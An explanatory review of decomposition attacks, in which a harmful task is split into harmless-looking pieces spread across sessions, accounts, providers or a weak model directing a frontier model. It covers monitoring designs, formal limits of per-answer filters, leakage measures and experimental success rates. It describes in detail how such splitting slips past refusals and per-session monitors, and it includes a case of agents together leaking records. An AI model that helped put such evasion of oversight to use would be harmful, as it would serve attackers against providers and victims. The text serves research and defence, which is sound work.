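# Harmful outcomes assembled from individually innocuous tasks across many AI models

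## How a harmful task is split among models, and what each one sees

AI models such as Claude and ChatGPT refuse many requests for help with crime. People can sometimes get that help anyway by splitting the job into pieces that each look ordinary, giving the pieces to different models, or to the same model on different occasions, and combining the results. Deliberately splitting a harmful task this way is called a decomposition attack. Harm can also arise by accident when several AI agents (models that carry out tasks with software tools instead of only answering questions) each do a reasonable piece of work and the pieces add up to damage that nobody wanted.

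People were splitting up harmful tasks long before AI. Suppose a fraudster wants to write to pensioners abroad, telling them they have won a prize and must pay a fee to collect it. The fraudster can't translate the letter, design a letterhead or post ten thousand envelopes, and so hires a translator, a designer and a mailing firm, who never meet.

The fraudster lacked the contractors' skills but was the only one who knew the purpose of the work. The translator had the best chance of noticing the fraud, because the text mentions the fee, but real competitions also write to their winners. The mailing firm might have wondered why every addressee was over seventy. The designer had almost nothing to go on. Anyone who saw all three orders together would probably have become suspicious, but only the fraudster was in a position to do so.

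If the contractors are AI models, all three may be the same system, used three times with no memory of the earlier jobs. A hundred such contractors also cost little more than three. *Benchmarking Mitigations Against Covert Misuse* (Brown, Sabbaghi and colleagues, 2025) cites a similar real case, in which people seeking remote jobs under false identities had a model draft their cover letters and answer interview questions, which are requests that honest applicants also make every day.

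### What a model service keeps and what it forgets

The provider is the company that runs a model and can see the requests sent to it. A user's program sends the provider a request, the model produces an answer, and by default the model carries nothing over to the next request. To continue a conversation, the program has to send the whole history again with each new message, as Anthropic's *Using the Messages API* explains. OpenAI's *Conversation state* likewise describes text requests as independent and stateless. A session is one such conversation or one run of an agent. At the start of a new session, the model is in the same position as the designer, with only the order in front of it.

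Some consumer apps let a model use information from earlier chats. Memory across chats is on by default in the personal plans of the Claude apps, according to Anthropic's *Use Claude’s chat search and memory to build on previous context*, and ChatGPT can draw on past chats when the user has memory enabled, according to OpenAI's *Memory in ChatGPT*. If a task is split across chats in these apps, a model may therefore see details of the earlier parts. But it would be a mistake to count on memory as a safeguard, because it exists to personalise answers, it keeps only selected details, and users can switch it off. OpenAI separately allows itself a limited use of earlier context for safety in rare, high-risk situations.

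Providers tie requests to accounts, but an account does not always correspond to one person. A business that builds an app on a model may send thousands of customers' requests through a single account. OpenAI's *Safety checks* recommends that developers give each of these end users a stable identifier, but does not require it. Some people also open several accounts.

Refusal training is one of two kinds of protection against harmful answers. NIST (2025), the US standards agency, describes how developers first train a model on a large amount of text, then on model answers and human ratings to curb harmful outputs. Frontier models, the most capable of their time, usually get this training. However, a model can respond only to what a session contains, so it has no reason to refuse a request that shows no sign of its harmful purpose. Open-weight models, which anyone can download and run without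 the developer's oversight, often have weaker refusal training, and users can remove it with some further training.

The other protection is a monitor, a system that reads the traffic. Anthropic runs several at once, using models specially trained or instructed to look for particular kinds of violation during the conversation (*Building safeguards for Claude*, 2025). A per-session monitor, which judges each session on its own, sees no more of the wider task than the model it watches. *Monitoring computer use via hierarchical summarization* (Sumers, Agarwal and colleagues) gives the example of a user who asks Claude to click a button on a website. The user may be testing the site or running a click farm, which cheats advertisers with fake clicks, and one click isn't enough to tell which. The paper's method is to have a model summarise each interaction and then summarise the summaries, typically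 for a single user, to show the pattern of use.

That is a cross-session monitor, which judges one account's sessions together. A cross-account monitor looks for related activity across different accounts. *Clio* (2024), a paper on a tool that groups conversations by subject, describes how Anthropic found and banned a network of automated accounts producing spam for search engines.

Both of these wider monitors need past traffic to compare, so someone must store it for a while. Many business customers do not want their data stored, and some have contracts that forbid it. In *Offering Zero Data Retention for frontier models* (2026), OpenAI acknowledged that its existing safety systems for such customers evaluated each interaction individually, and previewed a system meant to find patterns across related ones. Since June 2026, Anthropic has by default kept requests and answers for at least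 30 days on the models it considers a substantial step up in capability. In *Covered Models*, it says it does this because some misuse becomes detectable only across many requests.

### Five ways to spread a task

**Many sessions on one account.** A single user asks for the pieces of a harmful task in separate sessions. *Magnet* (2026), a paper on detecting this pattern, describes the harmful objective T as the union of capabilities c₁ to cₙ. No session contains the full combination, but the user collects the pieces one by one. The provider can still see the whole, because it holds every session under the same account. The defence that Brown and colleagues proposed in 2025 depends on being able to link sessions in this way. The defender keeps a running record of a user's queries under a stable identifier and blocks the user once enough evidence has accumulated.

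**Many accounts.** Every piece of the task still passes through one company's machines, but nothing obvious connects the pieces. Brown, Bhargav and colleagues (2026), in *Stateful Online Monitoring Catches Distributed Agent Attacks*, call monitors that score one context at a time "structurally blind" to this kind of misuse. The provider could see the whole task by comparing accounts, but it would have to find a handful of related sessions among perhaps millions of unrelated ones, nearly all of them legitimate.

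When the tasks are split among several providers, no company has all the pieces. Each sees a customer asking an ordinary question, so even an excellent cross-account monitor can find only one fragment. The attacker can see the whole, and the victim or the police may be able to reconstruct it afterwards. Companies do exchange some information. Anthropic, for example, publishes reports on misuse of its models and checks its own records against outside threat data. This probably helps most once someone has recognised an attack.

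**A weak open-weight model directing a frontier model.** *Adversaries Can Misuse Combinations of Safe Models* (Jones, Dragan and Steinhardt, 2024) observes that many malicious tasks mix parts that are hard but benign with parts that are easy but malicious. The frontier model can do the hard parts, which contain nothing for it to refuse. The weak model can't do those, but it will do the malicious parts. In the automated version, the weak model also generates the benign questions, then uses the answers to finish the original task. In the formal version, an adversary uses all the outputs so far to choose a model and a prompt in each round, and receives a new output. The adversary wins if some output meets the malicious condition, and fails if none does within a fixed number of rounds.

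The running transcript contains the whole task, and it stays with the adversary. The open-weight model may well receive the full purpose, but it runs on the attacker's own computer, where no provider can monitor it. The frontier model's provider sees a series of technical questions. In 2026, Brown and colleagues built a version with agents, in which a weaker open-weight supervisor gave narrow jobs to frontier agents that each started with a fresh session. The supervisor could not solve any of the difficult security exercises in a set alone, but it solved more than a third of them when it directed the agents. The layout resembles that of the 2025 espionage campaign against some thirty targets, in which an outside program gave Claude small, innocent-looking tasks. It can also be combined with the other ways of spreading a task, for example by having the supervisor send its questions through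 many accounts.

**A team of agents with no malicious user.** Suppose a company has one agent that copies customer records into a shared folder for analysis, and another that publishes that folder's contents on the company's website every night. Both agents follow their instructions, and the records become public. Nobody split up a harmful task or wanted this result, so it is not a decomposition attack. Schroeder de Witt, Krawiecka and colleagues (2025), in *Open Challenges in Multi-Agent Security*, call security in such systems "non-compositional", meaning that agents that are safe individually can form an unsafe system.

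A company that runs all the agents can see the whole task in its logs, if it keeps logs and someone reads them. When the agents belong to different owners, each owner sees only part of the task. *Agents of Chaos* (2026), a study of agents in social settings, describes responsibility as diffuse across owners, users and system designers when agents trigger one another's actions. Schroeder de Witt and colleagues argue that coordination between agents can be indistinguishable from benign interaction even to an observer who has every message. Their argument is most convincing for agents that deliberately hide their signals. In the example, anyone who read both agents' instructions together would easily notice the leak.

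### Jailbreaks and prompt injection

Two better-known attacks are easy to confuse with this one. NIST defines a jailbreak as an attack by the model's user to get around restrictions on its outputs, for instance by persuading it to do something it would normally refuse. In what NIST calls an indirect prompt injection, the attacker, usually someone other than the user, plants instructions in material the model will read, such as a web page or document. The model then follows them as if the user had written them.

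In both cases the model gives an answer or takes an action that it should not, and developers can try to train it to resist the persuasion or to treat what it reads as information rather than orders. A pure decomposition attack involves no such fault. Jones and colleagues stress that their adversary never circumvents the frontier model's safety mechanisms, and conclude that even a perfectly aligned model could contribute to harm without ever producing a malicious output. NIST's category for attacks that enable misuse fits this case badly, because it covers attackers who circumvent technical restrictions, and here every restriction may have worked as designed.

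A 2025 study by Brown and colleagues offers some evidence that the difference is visible inside a model. They mapped how Llama-3-8B, a small open-weight model, represents different prompts internally. Jailbreak prompts landed near harmful questions that models refuse. The split-up questions mostly landed near benign ones, and the more pieces the researchers cut a task into, the more benign the questions looked. The study used only one model and one set of questions, so it illustrates the problem but is weak evidence of how widespread it is.

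In practice, splitting a task and jailbreaking a model can overlap. An attacker who adds a false story to a subtask because the model would refuse the bare request is doing some of each.

### Knowledge, intent and capability

People who ask whether "the system" knew what it was doing tend to conflate three things that behave quite differently when spread across several models.

Capability adds up well. The fraudster who could not translate, design or post a letter ends up with a finished mailing. Researchers measure the gain as misuse uplift, the extra success an attacker gets from a model compared with the best they could do without it. In the notation of Brown and colleagues, for a set of malicious tasks T,

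Δ(T) = r_attack(T) − r_weak(T)

where r_attack is the share of tasks the attacker completes with the strong model's help and r_weak is the share that a weak, unguarded model completes alone. If the weak model manages 10 tasks in 100 and the attack manages 45, the uplift is 35 percentage points. If the weak model could already do 45, the uplift is zero, however alarming the tasks are. Adding up is not free, either. The union in *Magnet*'s notation leaves out the work of choosing the pieces and fitting them together, and whoever does that needs some skill.

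A provider may have every piece of a task in its records even though no employee, model or monitor has ever connected any two of them. Whether the provider then "knows" about the task depends partly on what the word means, but the answer can have important consequences.

Combining participants who have no harmful intent does not obviously create any. If a fraudster divides a job among three honest contractors, all the intent to defraud is the fraudster's from the beginning. Likewise, in the four ways of spreading a task that involve an attacker, the intent is the attacker's. In the accidental case there may be no harmful intent at all, even if the outcome looks planned from outside. *Who Owns This Agent?* (2026), a paper on tracing agents to their owners, distinguishes benign operators whose agents cause unintended harm from malicious operators who deploy agents to cause it. *A Criminology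 of Machines* (2025) similarly finds that criminal liability is relatively clear where someone built the agents for crime, but much less clear where the unlawful conduct emerged from the agents' interaction.

*Legal Responsibilities Using Autonomous Agents For Artificial Intelligence* (2026) compares looking for an intent spread across several collaborating agents to assigning responsibility to a corporation. Courts have long had to decide what a firm knows when each employee knows only a part, and some have accepted a collective knowledge doctrine, which attributes the employees' combined knowledge to the firm. A provider is in a similar position when the pieces of a harmful task are scattered across its sessions, so these rulings are the closest there is to a tested answer on whether divided knowledge counts as knowledge and whether it can ever substitute for intent.

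## Formal arguments about filters that judge one answer at a time

Several groups of researchers have set out to prove that no filter can stop every piece of a harmful task by checking each answer separately before it goes out. If such a filter existed, a provider would have little reason to connect scattered sessions. Most of the proofs are short, and what they mean for a real service depends largely on their assumptions.

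### Permitted parts and a forbidden whole

Glukhov, Shumailov and colleagues (2023), in *LLM Censorship*, describe a filter in the simplest possible way. The provider decides on a set P of permitted texts. If the model produces a text in P, the filter lets it through. If not, the filter replaces it with a text that is in P, such as a refusal. Now take a forbidden text w that someone can assemble from pieces e₁ to eₙ by following a plan S:

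w = S(e₁, e₂, …, eₙ)

The user requests each piece in a separate session. If all the pieces are in P, the filter correctly lets each one through, and the user assembles w afterwards. In the prize fraud, the pieces were the translated letter, the letterhead and the mailing, and S was the fraudster's idea of how they fitted together. Glukhov and colleagues note that Isaac Asimov used a similar loophole in his robot fiction, where several robots forbidden to harm people each do something apparently innocent, and a person ends up poisoned.

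The provider could respond by making P smaller. This doesn't help much, because any text can be broken into smaller units, down to single letters, and a model that isn't allowed to produce letters is useless. In the paper's extreme case, the filter allows only two outputs. Two outputs can encode a binary digit, so a user who could get the model to report a forbidden text one digit per session would eventually have all of it. Only a filter that always returned the same reply would prevent this. The extreme case assumes that the model follows such instructions reliably and that the provider doesn't check them.

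The general argument assumes less, but it still requires that the filter judge one text at a time, with no access to the other sessions or to S, and that each piece, and each request for one, be acceptable on its own. The user must also know S and which pieces to ask for, which is probably the hardest condition to meet. If the pieces are letters, the user must already know w to put them in order, so the model has contributed nothing. Glukhov and colleagues concede this, but add that a user may sometimes get the plan from the model too. A perfect filter on single answers can therefore let a user assemble a forbidden whole, but whether anyone gains misuse uplift that way is a separate question.

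The argument would not apply if the provider restricted the model to a short list of approved templates and checked every possible combination in advance. But the model would then be little more than a lookup table, and checking all the combinations could take an unreasonable amount of computation.

The same paper contains two results about single answers. The first is that no filter can sort all code correctly, because Rice's theorem (1953) implies that no algorithm can decide for every computer program whether its behaviour is permissible. Strictly, the theorem applies to idealised computers with unlimited memory. The second is that if a model can write its answer in a reversible code that the user knows and the filter doesn't, a consistent filter has to permit everything or nothing, because any harmless-looking text might be a forbidden answer in code. *On the Impossibility of Separating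 Intelligence from Judgment* (2025) uses a cryptographic assumption to show that, in the worst case, a filter with limited computing time cannot tell some harmful outputs from innocent ones. These results matter less when a harmful task is split up, because the pieces need no disguise.

*Safety is Non-Compositional* (2026) gives a similar proof about what agents can do. Suppose one agent has capability a, another has capability b, and a forbidden capability c requires both. Neither agent can reach c alone, but together they can, so checking agents separately cannot guarantee that a team of them is safe. This problem could not arise if every new capability required just one earlier one, because anything the pair could reach would then be something at least one of them could reach alone. The counterexample is deliberately minimal and doesn't show how often dangerous capabilities require such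 combinations, which is an empirical question.

### Measuring what an answer gives away

The example of the letters shows that the 2023 argument lacks a way to measure how much an answer helps. *Breach By A Thousand Leaks* (Glukhov, Han and colleagues, 2024) provides one. Earlier tests mostly asked whether an attacker could force a model to produce a particular forbidden output. This paper considers an "inferential adversary", who wants the answer to a forbidden question and is willing to work it out from harmless-looking material.

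Let p₀ be the probability that the attacker gives to the correct answer before talking to the model, and p₁ the probability afterwards. The impermissible information leakage is

L = p₁ × log(p₁ / p₀)

With logarithms to base 2, the unit is the bit. The logarithm alone would be about 3.17 bits for both a rise from 0.001 to 0.009 and a rise from 0.1 to 0.9, since both are ninefold. But an attacker at 0.009 still knows almost nothing, and multiplying by p₁ reflects this by giving 0.03 bits for the first rise and 2.85 for the second. A model that spells out letters for someone who already knows the text leaks nothing by this measure, because p₁ equals p₀.

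A defence has to work whatever the model answers, so the definition averages leakage over the possible answers. It counts only movement towards forbidden conclusions, because the provider doesn't mind if an attacker becomes certain of something harmless and wrong. A defence meets the standard for k questions and a limit ε if the expected leakage is at most ε for every choice of k questions and every attacker in a given class. This is demanding because the class may include someone whose background makes an apparently dull detail very revealing.

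Nobody can check every combination of k questions. The authors therefore limit each single answer to ε and prove what follows for the total when the defence has no memory of earlier sessions:

total leakage ≤ kε + D

D measures how much the answers depend on one another once the secret is fixed. If they don't depend on one another in this way, D is zero, and a hundred answers leak at most a hundred times as much as one. They may leak far less, for example if someone asks the same question a hundred times.

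D can also account for the entire leak. Suppose the secret is a single digit, 7. One document contains a random digit, say 4, and another contains the last digit of the secret plus the random digit, which is 1. Each document alone reveals nothing about the secret, so ε is zero, and a filter that passed both would have judged each correctly. Together they reveal the secret completely, so D is about 3.3 bits.

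### A secret of 20 bits

A code of 20 zeros and ones has 2²⁰, or 1,048,576, possible values, and an attacker with no information can only guess. Suppose the model will answer yes-or-no questions about the code, each revealing at most one bit. The first answer halves the possibilities, which seems to pose little danger because a guess would still have only a 1 in 524,288 chance of being right. After ten well-chosen questions, 1,024 codes remain, and after twenty, only one.

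Now suppose the provider wants to limit the expected leak to 5 bits over 20 questions. Each answer may then leak a quarter of a bit. Glukhov and colleagues offer a defence that they adapt from a method for protecting people who answer sensitive surveys. The system gives the real answer with probability t and otherwise returns something empty, with

t = ε / (the largest leak possible from one answer)

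Here t is 0.25 divided by 1, or 0.25. The attacker gets five real answers on average, which leaves about 32,768 possible codes. But an honest user also gets a real answer only one time in four. If empty replies are worthless, usefulness falls to exactly t wherever the provider applies the defence.

Even this limit protects less than it seems to. Five bits is an average, and about one attacker in seventy would get ten or more. The limit also covers only 20 questions. An attacker who could repeat each question until the system answered it would need about 80 questions to learn the whole code. To keep the expected leak at five bits over 80 questions, the provider would have to lower t to one in sixteen.

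*Bits Leaked per Query* (2025) derives a related rule for the minimum number of queries an attacker needs, which is log(1/error) divided by the information leaked per query, where "error" is the failure rate the attacker will accept. For a failure rate of one in a thousand, that means about 10 queries at one bit each, or 40 at a quarter of a bit. In tests on seven language models, the number of queries closely followed this inverse relationship with the information leaked per query. The tests covered jailbreaks, the extraction of hidden instructions, and relearning attacks, so they support the rule in general but provide little evidence about split tasks in particular.

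The survey-style defence is only one possibility, and a better one might cost honest users less. The authors prove a limit that applies to every defence meeting their standard for single answers:

U ≤ ε + H + G

U is how much an honest user can expect to learn about their own question from an answer. H is how uncertain someone who already knew the forbidden answer would still be about that question, and G is how much the reply reveals in favour of permitted conclusions. U can be no larger than the smallest value of H + G across forbidden questions and attackers.

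A locksmith whom the owner has asked to open the safe wants exactly the same information as the burglar, so H and G are zero and the locksmith can learn no more than ε. For someone asking how to bake bread, H is large and the theorem imposes no noticeable limit. The trade-off is therefore severe where honest and malicious users need the same facts, as in parts of biology and computer security, but the theorem doesn't imply that a safe model would be useless to most people.

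In practice a provider would struggle even to calculate t, because that requires finding the most revealing answer to any possible question for every attacker in the class. The defence remains theoretical, and the paper's experiments tested other safeguards.

### Leakage in experiments

For these experiments, Glukhov and colleagues used WMDP, a multiple-choice question set that serves as a proxy for hazardous knowledge. They chose questions that safety filters flagged as unsafe. A small attacking model first assigned each option a probability. It then sent up to six simpler questions, in two rounds of three, to a larger model behind filters, and answered the original question again. For comparison, the researchers ran PAIR, an automated jailbreak that rewrites a prompt until the larger model complies, with the same limit of six exchanges.

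The 2024 version used 35 biology and 64 chemistry questions. Average leakage was higher for splitting in all four comparisons:

| Attacking model | Subject | Splitting | Jailbreak |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mistral-7B | Biology | 0.95 | 0.43 |
| Mistral-7B | Chemistry | 0.48 | 0.32 |
| Llama-3.1-8B | Biology | 0.59 | 0.28 |
| Llama-3.1-8B | Chemistry | 0.38 | 0.16 |

The difference for Mistral in chemistry could easily be due to chance (p = 0.32), but the other three differences were statistically significant. Splitting also triggered fewer flags. With Mistral as the attacker, the filters raised about 0.3 flags per attack in each subject, compared with 1.15 in biology and 2.07 in chemistry for the jailbreak.

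The final version, *Breach by a Thousand Leaks* (Glukhov, Han and colleagues, 2025), used 126 questions in biology, 283 in chemistry and 335 in computer security, with three attacking models and four larger ones. Splitting again leaked more on average, even against a model that the researchers had put through "unlearning", training meant to remove hazardous knowledge. Unlearning had cut that model's WMDP score from 66% to 37.5%. On one biology question, the attacker's confidence in the correct option rose from 10% to 98.5% with splitting, compared with 80% with the jailbreak.

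Splitting often failed, too. The attacking model left out context that the larger model needed, especially in questions about a particular piece of code. Sometimes its "simpler" question just repeated the original. The authors suspect that some purely factual questions cannot be split into useful parts.

The results show that filters on single exchanges can miss information that helps a small model. It is less clear how much they imply about danger. The attacker chose from a few options that included the correct answer, which is much easier than planning something from scratch. The baseline was what the small model already knew, so the experiment doesn't show whether the larger model helped more than a textbook or a search engine would have. Domain experts also had not considered the questions explicitly dangerous.

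### Several models and one test of the result

Glukhov and colleagues ask what one filtered model gives away. Jones and colleagues put their attacker, who chooses among several models round by round, into notation. The strategy a for round n takes the set M of available models, the transcript τ of earlier rounds and a test r (1 if an output is what the attacker wants, 0 if it isn't), and yields a prompt xₙ and a model mₙ:

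a(M, τ, r) = (xₙ, mₙ)

The model returns oₙ = mₙ(xₙ), and the attacker wins if r(oₙ) = 1 within N rounds.

The test applies to one output at a time, so this argument differs from the one in *LLM Censorship* (2023). If every model in M had a perfect filter that blocked exactly the outputs satisfying r, Jones and colleagues' attacker could never win, so the attacker needs at least one model that will produce the malicious output, such as a weak open-weight model. In *LLM Censorship*, the attacker can win even against perfect filters, because the person assembles the forbidden text and no model ever outputs it. In Jones and colleagues' experiments, combining a weak model with another model often succeeded where neither did well alone.

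The definition is trivial unless the attacker is also limited in some way. Someone who can write the malicious output unaided can simply ask a model to copy it, and would then count as having "misused" a single safe model. Jones and colleagues describe two realistic limits. The first is that the misuse has to run automatically, so a person must fix the strategy beforehand. The second is that the models are better than people at the task. They mainly study the first.

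*Cross-Session Decomposition Attacks* (2026) gives another reason to expect the problem to grow. Training brings a model's answers to permitted questions closer to the useful answers in its training data. The paper proves a bound that connects the remaining gap to the probability that the combined answers produce a forbidden output. A better model can therefore make scattered harmful knowledge easier to reconstruct, even if the filter is as good as before. The argument applies only to knowledge that already exists in scattered form.

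### Rare attackers among ordinary users

The arguments so far assume that the filter is given the exact set of texts to permit. A real monitor can only estimate which sessions are malicious, and few are. Suppose a provider handles 10 million sessions a day, of which 100, or one in 100,000, are malicious. Its monitor flags 90% of the malicious sessions and 1% of the benign ones.

The monitor catches 90 of the 100 malicious sessions but also flags 1% of the other 9,999,900, or about 100,000. Precision is below 0.1%, so a reviewer would go through roughly 1,100 flags to find one malicious session. If each flag took five minutes to review, the provider would need more than a thousand people working eight-hour days. For half of the flags to be correct, the false-positive rate would have to fall to about nine in a million.

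These figures are invented, and a recall of 90% is generous for split tasks, whose pieces look like ordinary work. Such a flag is 90 times as likely in a malicious session as in a harmless one (90% against 1%). An ordinary-looking subtask might contain only a clue that is twice as likely under misuse as in harmless use. Several clues together can provide stronger evidence, so some monitors follow a user over time to try to collect them. *Cross-Session Decomposition Attacks* notes that defences increasingly treat detection as inference from a sequence of requests.

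The arithmetic is Bayes' rule in its odds form. Start with odds of misuse of one in 100,000 and multiply by the strength of each independent clue. For ten clues, each twice as likely under misuse:

(1 / 100,000) × 2¹⁰ = 1,024 / 100,000

This is a probability of about 1%. If each clue is three times as likely under misuse, the factor is 3¹⁰, or 59,049, and the probability rises to about 37%. With the weaker clues, it would take 17 to make misuse more likely than not.

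The calculation also assumes that all ten clues appear and that they are independent. Missing clues would lower the odds. More seriously, a student on a computer security course may produce all ten for the same innocent reason, and multiplying them as if they were independent would make the student look like a criminal. If a provider overlooked this, many of its false alarms would involve the people with the best reasons to ask.

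### Worst cases, ordinary attackers and a record of the past

In *Position*, a revised version of the 2023 paper, Glukhov, Shumailov and colleagues (2024) say that they concentrate on worst cases and that demanding complete verifiability may be too conservative. Their proofs concern what a filter can guarantee. An attacker who knows the plan and asks the right questions can defeat a filter that judges single answers, but this doesn't mean that most attackers can, or that the filter isn't worth using. Many may not know how to divide the task, and some will ask for the whole thing. A filter that stops these people is useful, though a theorem can't establish how many there are.

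The authors also exclude "global methods", which use more than one input or output. They think split tasks would still cause problems for these methods, but accept that their strict impossibility result for output filters would not apply to them. The leakage bound similarly assumes a defence that keeps no record of earlier sessions.

If the provider keeps a record of past questions, it can answer the first five about the code in the 20-bit example and refuse all later ones, instead of refusing three in four at random. The attacker then learns at most 5 bits, regardless of luck, and an honest user who asks five or fewer questions loses nothing. The limit still makes the service less useful, but only for people who ask many questions about the same sensitive subject.

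To do this, the provider must recognise which questions concern the code. This is easy in the example but hard in practice, because the attacker does not reveal the plan S and the same pieces may belong to many innocent projects. The provider must also know who is asking, because with a limit of five answers per account, an attacker can get all 20 bits from four unlinked accounts. *Position* says that dividing requests among sessions, accounts or public models "ensures impossibility of tracking" the wider context. This claim is too strong for sessions on one account, and perhaps for several accounts at the same company, but much more plausible for separate companies.

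## Experiments on how much harm permitted answers add up to

The proofs don't show how often splitting a task works in practice or how much an attacker gains by it. Since 2024, several research groups have tried to measure both. They give models a set of harmful tasks, sometimes whole and sometimes in pieces, and count how many the models complete. The hardest part is establishing what the attacker could have done without the frontier model.

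### Pairs of models that fail alone

Jones and colleagues first released their experiments in 2024 and published them at ICML, a large machine learning conference, in 2025. They mainly tested whether models could write a working program with a deliberate security flaw, which an attacker might try to slip into widely used software. They had Claude 3 Opus write 100 programming problems and three possible flaws for each, which gave 300 test cases. A frontier model did the difficult, legitimate part of each job, and a weak open-weight model did the rest.

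Each model also attempted the task alone in two ways. In the first, it received the whole task in a single request, and in the second, it did both parts of the split task itself. Splitting can help even a model working alone, for example by letting it deal with one thing at a time, so the second baseline is needed to tell whether a pair's success came from splitting the task or from combining the models.

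Llama 2 70B, one of the weak models, succeeded in 2% of cases with a single request and in 3.3% when it split the task. Claude 3 Opus succeeded in none with either method and refused nearly every request. Together, the two models succeeded in 42.7% of cases. Results depended heavily on the pair. Mistral 7B and Claude 3 Opus had the highest success rate, 49.7%, but Mistral 7B reached 24.3% alone, so Claude 3 Opus added less. Llama 2 13B never exceeded 4% in any pairing.

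GPT-4 graded the outputs, about 12,000 in all. Jones and colleagues thought security experts would be too expensive, and some experts found the programs hard to judge without an AI's help. GPT-4 presumably made mistakes, but they could produce the jump from 3% to 43% only if it graded the pairs far more leniently than the single models. Claude also generated the programming problems, and real attackers may want something different.

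A smaller experiment in the same paper tested the making of sexually explicit pictures that a commercial image generator refuses to produce. The researchers labelled the pictures themselves instead of using an AI grader, in shuffled order and without knowing which system had made each one. For 100 unrealistic scenes, neither generator alone had a success rate above 2%, but the two together reached 30%.

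In both of these tests, a person had worked out in advance how to split the task. The gain was smaller when the weak model had to split the task itself. On 130 hacking scripts, Mixtral 8x7B succeeded 10.8% of the time alone and 21.5% with help from Claude 3 Opus.

Jones and colleagues did not try very hard to jailbreak the frontier models, and they say that better jailbreaks might have outperformed splitting the work between models on some of the tasks. Brown and colleagues found in 2025 that newer guarded models, such as Claude 3.5 Sonnet and GPT-4o, do not refuse the earlier paper's example tasks. A task does not need to be split if a frontier model will do all of it on request. The 2024 experiments are therefore mostly of historical interest, as the first demonstration that two models can together complete tasks that each fails at alone.

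### Questions chosen to measure uplift

To measure misuse uplift, Brown and colleagues wanted questions that weak models fail, guarded frontier models refuse, and strong models without such guards can answer. If weak models could answer a question, a frontier model's help would add nothing. If guarded frontier models answered it, an attacker could simply ask them. A question that no model can answer can't be used to test safeguards.

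Few questions meet all three. The researchers had GPT-4.1 rewrite existing multiple-choice questions to be harder and more dangerous. They kept the questions on which several strong, willing models agreed, then narrowed these to the ones Claude Sonnet refused, and finally to the ones small models got wrong in at least four out of five runs. About one question in a hundred passed every filter, which left 50 in biology. Because the researchers used agreement between models as the answer key, a few of the "correct" answers may be wrong.

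The attacker was Qwen2.5-7B, a small open-weight model, which could send the frontier model up to 12 requests per question. The researchers compared splitting with four jailbreaks under the same limit. The table gives the percentage of correct answers for each method, including an improved version of splitting in which the small model had some extra training.

| Frontier model | Asked directly | Best of four jailbreaks | Splitting |
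|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 | 1.3 | 18.7 | 50.6 |
| o3 | 31.3 | 56.7 | 68.8 |
| GPT-4o | 42.0 | 70.7 | 74.0 |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 3.0 | 46.7 | 46.0 |
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | 15.0 | 67.3 | 65.6 |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 64.7 | 88.7 | 82.0 |
| o3-mini | 77.7 | 86.1 | 81.2 |

Splitting was far better than any jailbreak against GPT-5, but on four of the seven models the best jailbreak did as well or better. The comparison slightly favours jailbreaks, because the best of the four was chosen after the results were known. Brown and colleagues think that splitting has the greatest advantage against the most heavily guarded models, where jailbreaks tend to fail. GPT-5 fits this explanation, but Claude 3.5 Sonnet fits it less well, because it refused nearly as many direct questions as GPT-5 and the best jailbreak still matched splitting.

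The rise from 1.3% to 50.6% makes GPT-5's contribution look larger than it was. A refusal counts as a wrong answer, so a model that refuses everything scores zero, while someone guessing among four options would get about 25%. In a control without a frontier model, Qwen split the questions and answered the pieces itself, scoring between 28% and 33%. Compared with that control, GPT-5 added perhaps 20 percentage points, or about ten questions out of 50, which is substantial but less than half the gain the first comparison suggests.

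GPT-5 also answered only 48.3% of the split-up questions. Many of them evidently still looked suspicious enough for a cautious model to decline. The measured gain is therefore what a small model achieves with rather clumsy splitting, and better splitting might increase it.

Brown and colleagues tested whether splitting helps simply because the frontier model does more work when it answers a dozen questions instead of one. They used WMDP, the question set that Glukhov and colleagues had used to measure leakage. Claude 3.5 and 3.7 Sonnet answered more than 99.9% of the WMDP questions without refusing, and splitting these questions lowered the score. Something is lost when a weak model takes a question apart and puts the answers back together, so splitting helps the attacker only when the frontier model would refuse the original question.

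The uplift from a frontier model's answers also depends on the attacker's own model. Qwen3-235B, a much larger open-weight model, scored 73% both on its own and with GPT-5's answers, so the uplift was zero. Qwen2.5-72B rose from 68% to 78%. Llama-3.1-405B rose much more, from 34% to 71%, but it started low partly because it refused some of the questions, and an attacker could train it not to refuse. The researchers spent less effort tuning the attack for these models, so the true uplift may be somewhat higher. Still, a provider's answers seem to matter less as open-weight models catch up, at least for questions of a fixed difficulty.

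The results for computer security were weaker. The gains were modest, there were only 15 questions, and the frontier models refused fewer of them in the first place.

### One request, one conversation or separate sessions

In the experiments so far, the frontier model always received the pieces of a task separately, so it's unclear whether it would still answer them if it saw them all together. *Magnet* (August 2026) tests this by changing only how the model receives the same pieces: all in one request, one after another in a single conversation, or each in a new session.

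The researchers tested nine models on two scenarios, one about phishing and one about an improvised incendiary weapon. They ran every combination of model, scenario and delivery method 20 times, for a total of 1,080 runs. The average success rate was 18.7% for a single request, 26% over one conversation and 37.4% over separate sessions. The 95% confidence intervals for the three rates did not overlap.

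The reasons for failure also changed. Some attempts failed because the model refused, and others because a later session lacked context that an earlier one should have passed on. Refusals made up a smaller share of the failures as the pieces moved further apart, which is what one would expect if models refuse less often when they see less of the whole task. However, an AI grader classified the failures and counted every one that was not a clear refusal as lost context, so it may have misclassified some polite evasions.

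Two of the nine models, Gemini 2.5 Pro and GPT-5.4, showed no meaningful rise from one form of delivery to the next. *Magnet* suggests that their developers may have balanced caution and usefulness differently, but this is a guess. With 20 runs per combination, the experiment is too small to rank individual models.

The researchers wrote a checklist for each scenario and counted a run as a success if the combined output met at least half of it. This is a rather generous standard, and they describe the 50% threshold as a convention. Someone with half of a phishing kit may have saved some work but can't defraud anyone yet. A stricter threshold would have changed all three rates, perhaps by different amounts.

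The AI grader scored at least one item inconsistently. In the phishing scenario, it recorded that GPT-5.6 Sol never produced one of the main components, but in about a fifth of the runs it gave the model a point for a desirable property of that component. These points were too few to push a run over the threshold on their own, but they may have helped runs that were already close to it.

The confidence intervals reflect chance variation between runs but not the choice of scenarios. The experiment repeats only two tasks, hundreds of times each, and a third might behave quite differently. The steady rise from 18.7% to 37.4% is therefore good evidence that separating the pieces reduces refusals in these two tasks. The experiment does not measure uplift, because it has no baseline for an attacker without a frontier model.

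### Capability laundering

*Divide, Consult, Conquer* (Russinovich, Bullwinkel et al., 2026), from researchers at Microsoft, is the most careful attempt to isolate a frontier model's contribution. It studies "capability laundering", in which a weak open-weight model directs a frontier model in an attack. The weak model, whose refusals have been removed, works on the task itself and queries the frontier model only for technical details it lacks, using a new session each time.

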